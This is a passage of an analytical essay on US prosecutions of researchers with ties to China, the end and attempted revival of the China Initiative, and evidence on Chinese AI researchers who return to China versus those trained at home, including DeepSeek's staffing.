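Taking a job in China is generally legal, and so is a part-time post there if the researcher discloses it and the employer agrees. Knowingly hiding such a post from a federal agency can be a crime, even if the researcher never gives China anything secret. Stealing trade secrets is a crime whether or not a recruitment program is involved.

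The AI cases range from theft to open academic work. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. He had applied to a talent program in Shanghai. Zhu Songchun, by contrast, worked openly at UCLA before he moved to Beijing. Newsweek reported in 2023 that the US government had given him $30 million, and House committee chairs opened an inquiry into such funding. Winning grants is legal, so the main questions in a case like Zhu's are what he told the agencies about his work in China and whether they had asked.

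The best argument against broad restrictions is that they would probably fail. Zwetsloot (2020), in *China’s Approach to Tech Talent Competition*, points out that Chinese students whom America turns away can go to Australia, Britain, Canada or elsewhere, where Chinese companies and universities can still recruit them. He also argues that Chinese officials see America's ability to keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their plans, so driving those researchers out would help Beijing. He recommends narrower measures, coordinated with allies.

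China also recruits partly by ancestry. Ni and Weinstein explain that its programs distinguish "overseas" recruits, who belong to the Chinese diaspora, from "foreign" ones, who do not. An investigator who starts from a list of recruits will therefore have mostly suspects of Chinese origin. This makes it easy to treat Chinese origin itself as grounds for suspicion, which would be a mistake.

### The China Initiative

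The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on November 1, 2018 (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). Its stated aim was to stop the theft of American technology and trade secrets. Dunning complains that the goals were vague from the start, since they covered both the hacking of companies and Chinese propaganda on campuses. He writes that most of the cases involved scientists who had failed to disclose links to China when they applied for American funding.

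The results in court were mixed. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had joined the Thousand Talents Plan, of tax offenses and of lying to federal authorities about his ties to China. Prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing anything. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022. They had misunderstood what the funding rules required him to disclose.

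Nine in ten defendants were ethnically Chinese, according to the Economist's *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins*. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because even a fair program aimed at China would have charged mostly people with Chinese connections. The failed prosecutions are better evidence of bias, because the government brought charges it could not support.

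Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech, quoted by WorldECR (2022), he said that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised to remain "relentless" against the Chinese government and, as WFDD (2022) reported, stood behind the cases still pending. The practical change was closer supervision by Olsen's division, which Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022) describes as taking an active role in decisions such as whether to treat a case as a civil matter instead of a crime.

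The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative* presented the decision to end the program as a surrender to activists, and noted that the Justice Department's website listed eight successful cases from 2021 besides Lieber's. Those convictions are a reason to keep prosecuting espionage and theft, but they don't show that such cases needed a program named after one country. David Laufman, a former head of the department's counterintelligence section, told WFDD that the department could counter the threat from China "without the need for an inflammatory moniker".

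Some members of Congress wanted to revive the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that directed the Justice Department to re-establish a China-focused office, according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. Representative Judy Chu and Senator Mazie Hirono, both Democrats, had written to the appropriators to object. More than 1,000 academics and advocates also campaigned against it, and the bill the House passed in January 2026 left the instruction out, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026).

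Investigations can increase without a formal program. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Chen, told a panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He added that most of the new investigations had not yet led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher represents accused scientists, so he sees these cases from the defense side. Without charges, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence is stronger than it was in Hu's or Chen's case.

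The later careers of Chen and Lieber do not quite follow Qian's. Chen stayed at MIT, though he told Bloomberg that he would never be the same. Lieber, who was born in Philadelphia, took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

### The contrarian case of Gao Huajian

In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) challenge an assumption behind much of this debate, that a scientist's move to China is a major loss for America and a major gain for China. Hannas was once the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. He and his colleagues take technology transfer seriously, but they think much of it happens before anyone moves.

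Western writers begin with who returns. According to a paper in *Science*, scientists who accepted China's offer of a place in the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan typically ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 percent and held more senior credentials. The very best may therefore be less likely to go. According to a separate 2022 review, recruits' output fell by 30 percent after they returned.

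Scientists who stay abroad can help China from there. In 1994 Beijing issued rules to subsidize short working visits, and in 2001 it encouraged scholars overseas to serve the country "through multiple means". In one version, which Chinese officials call "dual bases", a scientist has positions both in China and abroad. Hannas and colleagues believe the policy began as a way to soften the brain drain and worked so well that the government is in no hurry to end it.

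Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of materials, is their main example. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1988, became a full professor at Stanford, worked at a Max Planck institute in Germany and joined Brown University in the mid-2000s. He moved to Tsinghua only in January 2024, after about 40 years abroad and 533 papers. But while in Germany he was "overseas director" of a Chinese Academy of Sciences materials laboratory in Shenyang. In the years before his return, he worked in China for more than two months a year and gave over 100 lectures and reports there.

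Gao also trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdocs, more than 20 of whom went back to China and became prominent there. One of them, Wei Yujie, worked at the Institute of Mechanics that Qian founded and now directs a state laboratory in the field. Gao had also worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but Hannas and colleagues do not accuse him of breaking any law. By the time he accepted the job at Tsinghua, China had been benefiting from his work for about two decades.

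Keeping a scientist in America doesn't keep the scientist's knowledge there, but Hannas and colleagues still want scientists to stay. They recommend better pay, faster citizenship for top researchers, clear rules on sharing data and an end to prosecutions for "marginal infractions". They would also copy China's method by encouraging scientists who have returned to China to keep working with American institutions.

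The weakest part of their case is using publications to measure what China gains. The difference between the top 15 and the top 10 percent is small, and a drop in output may partly reflect the time it takes to set up a new laboratory. More importantly, papers don't measure secret or organizational work. Judged by his papers, Qian's return would probably look like a failure, since he spent much of his time back in China running a missile program. Hannas and colleagues also note that the information in a returnee's head grows less relevant with time. American officials reasoned the same way about Qian and overlooked his ability to train engineers and organize their work. Gao is only one scientist, and the three analysts themselves call for broader research into how typical he is.

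They mention four returnees in connection with AI: Zhu Songchun, the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum, the neuroscientist Pu Muming and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. But they do not study what any of them did for China before or after returning. The argument probably applies to university researchers in AI, who publish, travel and train students much as Gao did. It applies less well to people at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose most valuable methods are often secret. An employee there could hardly also direct a laboratory in Beijing, so China may have much more to gain from hiring one outright.

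## What the evidence says about returnees and Chinese AI

Many more Chinese scientists return home each year than 20 years ago. In AI, though, China seems to have gained more from graduates who stayed than from researchers who came back.

### How many are returning

Three figures from the fall of 2026 look hard to reconcile, and none of them measures how many AI researchers have returned to China. The first is the number of scientists returning to China each year, which rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The other two come from a single study, which found that more of the world's elite AI researchers now work in China (41 percent) than in the United States (34 percent), yet there are 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every American one in China.

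*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes a working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues. They collected more than 600,000 papers from highly selective journals and guessed each author's ethnicity from the name. They counted a person with a Chinese name as a returnee when the person's affiliation changed from an overseas institution to a Chinese one. Nearly 10,000 people made that move, more than half from the United States.

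The journals cover chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the count misses most of them. It may also exaggerate the growth, because it probably includes returnees only after they publish in one of these journals from China, which was rare in 2004. Authors based in China contributed to about 4 percent of the papers in 2003 and 27 percent in 2022.

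The AI figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in machine learning, from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own. In 2022 the United States had led China by 46 percent to 27.

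The sample of 25,000 people is large for a group described as elite. It also leaves out company researchers who don't publish, and it probably misses more of them in the United States than in China, because the leading American companies are more secretive about their methods.

The 30-to-1 ratio is easy to misread because the only returnees it includes are those who went abroad before college. Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country of the first degree. They divided the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States by the number of American-origin researchers working in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Pittsburgh and went home is a Chinese-origin researcher in China, and is not counted in either number. Qian, whose first degree was from Shanghai, would have been counted among the Chinese-origin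 researchers in the United States in 1949, but not after he returned to China in 1955.

The 30-to-1 ratio shows that China attracts very few people who went to college in America. The New York Times story that The Straits Times reprinted describes the one researcher in that ratio as having made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) restated this as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America, which can be misread as a count of people going home.

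Researchers with first degrees from China account for nearly all of China's leading share of the Carnegie Endowment's sample. In 2025, 57 percent of the sample had a first degree from China, and 69 percent of those people worked there. They made up about 39 percent of the sample, while everyone working in China made up 41 percent. In 2022, the equivalent figures were about 26 and 27 percent. Roughly half of the increase came from China producing a larger share of the world's researchers, and the rest from a larger proportion of them working there. An Economist count of researchers at the same conference, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also found that nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had remained in China.

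The 69 percent includes both people who came back and people who never left, so it doesn't show how many returned. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, measured returns more directly by tracking 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions when they had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were working in China and three were elsewhere. An average of fewer than two a year had gone back, during a period that included the China Initiative and the pandemic.

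The sample is small and offers little evidence about students who have finished their degrees since, who may be going home more often. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, an Asian business news site, that about 30 percent of the AI researchers in the student's circle were returning, but that is one person's impression. Among Chinese recipients of American science and engineering doctorates in all fields, the share who stay in the United States has fallen from more than 90 percent to roughly 83 percent. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*, a CNN report by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, counted at least 85 scientists who had left American institutions for full-time jobs at Chinese ones since the start of 2024. Just over half a dozen were AI experts. The count includes only moves that reporters could find, and it leaves out people who joined companies.

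| Source | People counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions | Authors in selective science journals | Moves to China per year | 31 in 2004; 1,409 in 2022 |
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors | Country of work | 41% China; 34% US |
| Carnegie Endowment | The same authors | Chinese-educated researchers in the US per American-educated researcher in China | 30 to 1 |
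| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the US in 2019 | Country of work in 2025 | 87 US; 10 China; 3 elsewhere |

These findings are compatible. Returns in the natural sciences have grown quickly from a tiny base. Most established Chinese AI researchers in America have stayed there, but China has overtaken the United States anyway by training and keeping so many new ones.

### Whether recruits do better work in China

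The main evaluation of a recruitment program is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang. They studied the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, which recruited across the sciences, and compared its recruits with similar scientists who stayed overseas. The recruits published more after they returned, both in prestigious journals and in less prestigious ones.

Most of the gain was in papers with the recruit as last author, which in laboratory sciences usually means the person who runs the lab. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to more funding and larger teams. On this evidence, the program worked more by giving good scientists their own laboratories sooner than by finding exceptional ones. Scientists who accepted its offers were strong, but those who declined ranked somewhat higher, as Hannas and colleagues emphasize.

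This result is hard to reconcile with the 2022 review that found a 30 percent drop in recruits' output. Shi and colleagues' comparison with people who stayed also has a weakness. They can match scientists on their past papers, but it's harder to match them on their prospects, and a scientist who expects to wait years for an independent job in America has more reason to accept an offer from China.

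The newer Stanford data suggest that how returnees compare with scientists who stayed in the United States depends on the field. Chemists who went back outperformed similar colleagues who stayed, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. Returning physicists did slightly better than Chinese colleagues in America but worse than non-Chinese ones. Better scientists also became more likely to return, relative to weaker ones, but nearly all of that shift was in chemistry.

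Returnees also seem to help the people around them. Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had coauthors abroad, to separate the effect of working with a returnee from that of having any international contact. These scientists' citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent in the year of their first joint paper with a returnee, and the gain reached about 15 percent after three years. One additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a gain of roughly 17 percent among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee.

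The last figure seems too large for the returnee alone to explain. Universities that can attract people from abroad often buy equipment and hire other good scientists at the same time. Citations may also rise because a returnee introduces local authors to a wider network, even if the research doesn't get much better.

None of this research is about AI specifically. Having money and many students may help a professor in AI, as it does in chemistry. But a chemist who returns to China can buy most of the necessary equipment, while an AI researcher may have worse access to advanced chips there than in California.

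### Push and pull

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a PNAS paper by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that America is driving scientists away. In the winter when the China Initiative was ending, they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Nearly nine in ten still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

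Thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving. The scientists also chose whether to respond to the survey, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results, because fear could have led some to answer and others to stay silent. Xie and colleagues also traced affiliations on published papers and found a steady increase in moves to China. This supports the survey but can't show how many people moved out of fear.

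Sheehan and Zhuang describe other pressures. Visa renewals took so long that some students did not know whether they could finish their degrees, and several researchers said American customs officers had searched their devices or their friends'. Flights between the United States and China were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025. Even so, almost nine in ten of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed.

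The timing also suggests that American policy is only part of the explanation. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) dates the acceleration in returns to the 2010s, but the China Initiative didn't begin until November 2018. China's research budgets were growing over the same period. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years earlier, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but that by 2025 China had plenty of such work. Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit people who might go home.

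Ma, one of the two researchers behind the Carnegie Endowment count, thinks both forces matter, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). He calls China's AI industry "formidable". The study also lists tighter American visa rules as a cause, especially those for graduate students in technical fields.

Some reasons for returning have little to do with either government's science policy. ICAS, a Washington think tank, points out that China's one-child policy produced roughly 150 million only children. The oldest are now in their thirties and forties, and many have aging parents and no siblings to help care for them. A generous American visa would not solve that problem, and Chinese recruiters may get credit for returns that families had already decided on.

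The newest American measures could change how many researchers return to China. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. According to Xie, Chinese universities see the changes in American policy as "a gift from Trump". It will take a while to know how large the effect is, because many of the researchers in the 2025 data chose where to study or work years earlier.

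### Who builds the leading models

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese AI company that relies mainly on people trained at home. Its R1 model upset markets and American assumptions in January 2025. That April, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) traced the education and careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. More than half had never left China to study or work.

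A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and expanded the list to 356 people. Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so DeepSeek relied heavily on people who were not returnees. The share would still be 41 percent if all 85 people with unknown affiliations had worked abroad, and 65 percent if none had.

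Foreign experience seems to be more common among the senior staff, the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, than among the authors as a whole. Only ten of the 31 are known to have had careers entirely in China, though the other 21 may include some with unknown affiliations. Eighty of the 356 authors had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. Most of the 80 are now in China.

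An author list does not show who had the important ideas, and a foreign affiliation could mean a doctorate or a short visit. Citation counts are not much help either, because they rose for everyone when DeepSeek's own papers became famous. The update shows that China can staff a leading AI company mostly with home-trained people, but not that the company would have done as well without the others.

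Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the usual counterexample. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars. Its models are among the best open-weight models, and many American startups now build on them.

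Yang, a returnee, is more fairly compared with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, than with DeepSeek's staff, though people often make the latter comparison. Liang studied at Zhejiang University and did not train abroad, and both men built leading companies. A study of Moonshot's author lists, like the one Zegart and Johnston did for DeepSeek, would be more informative than comparing two founders. It may well show that Yang also employs mostly home-trained people.

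Returnees seem to be more common among leaders than among staff. Of the ten people whom Sheehan and Zhuang found back in China, two had founded companies, two had senior roles at large technology companies and five were professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed in America had founded companies there. These numbers are small, and people who plan to start a company may be the most likely to move. But the numbers fit the DeepSeek data, as does the case of Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left OpenAI for a leading role at Tencent.

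The line between the two groups is also blurry. A student who never leaves Beijing counts as home-trained, but may have learned machine learning from a professor who came back with an American doctorate. In that case, the professor's return may have mattered a great deal.

### AI and the missile program

In 1956 China had very few people who could design a missile, and the state put them in a single secret academy. It now has thousands of trained AI researchers, so one more good one is useful but unlikely to change what the country can do. At ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the contributions from the top 50 institutions, and its universities took the first four places, according to The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026).

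Chinese AI companies also compete with one another. If DeepSeek turns down a good idea, a researcher can take it to Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent, or start a company. Qian was influential partly because the leadership listened to him and there was only one program to direct. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that Chinese policy and capital support the spread of the country's open models, but the state is backing several companies rather than running a weapons academy, as it did in Qian's time.

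AI knowledge is also easier to obtain than rocket knowledge was. Rocket designs were secret, so China needed people who had worked on them or a government willing to hand them over, as the Soviet Union did for a few years. Researchers in Beijing can read most AI papers on the day they appear and can download many models. They may also train their own models on answers collected from closed American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee believes much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted in this way. If that is right, American models have played part of the role that the Soviet missile played in the 1950s, and returnees and home-trained researchers do not together deserve all the credit. However, the committee is arguing for restrictions, and copying answers would not explain the original methods in DeepSeek's papers.

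The comparison with Qian fits better when returnees know secrets from inside the leading American companies. Someone who has helped train a frontier model may know which experiments failed and how to organize the work, which published papers probably don't explain. Qian offered China similar knowledge. A few people leaving OpenAI or Google for Chinese companies could therefore matter out of proportion to their number, especially if those companies put them in charge.

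Returnees can't bring computing power with them. The United States has a large lead in access to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, so a returnee may have less computing power in Beijing than at their old job. Good researchers can get more out of a limited supply of chips, but they can't replace the factories that make them. If a few returnees could now do for China what Qian did, they may be semiconductor engineers, because chipmaking depends much more than AI research on unpublished experience. Qiming, the successor to the Thousand Talents Plan, already recruits for chipmaking.
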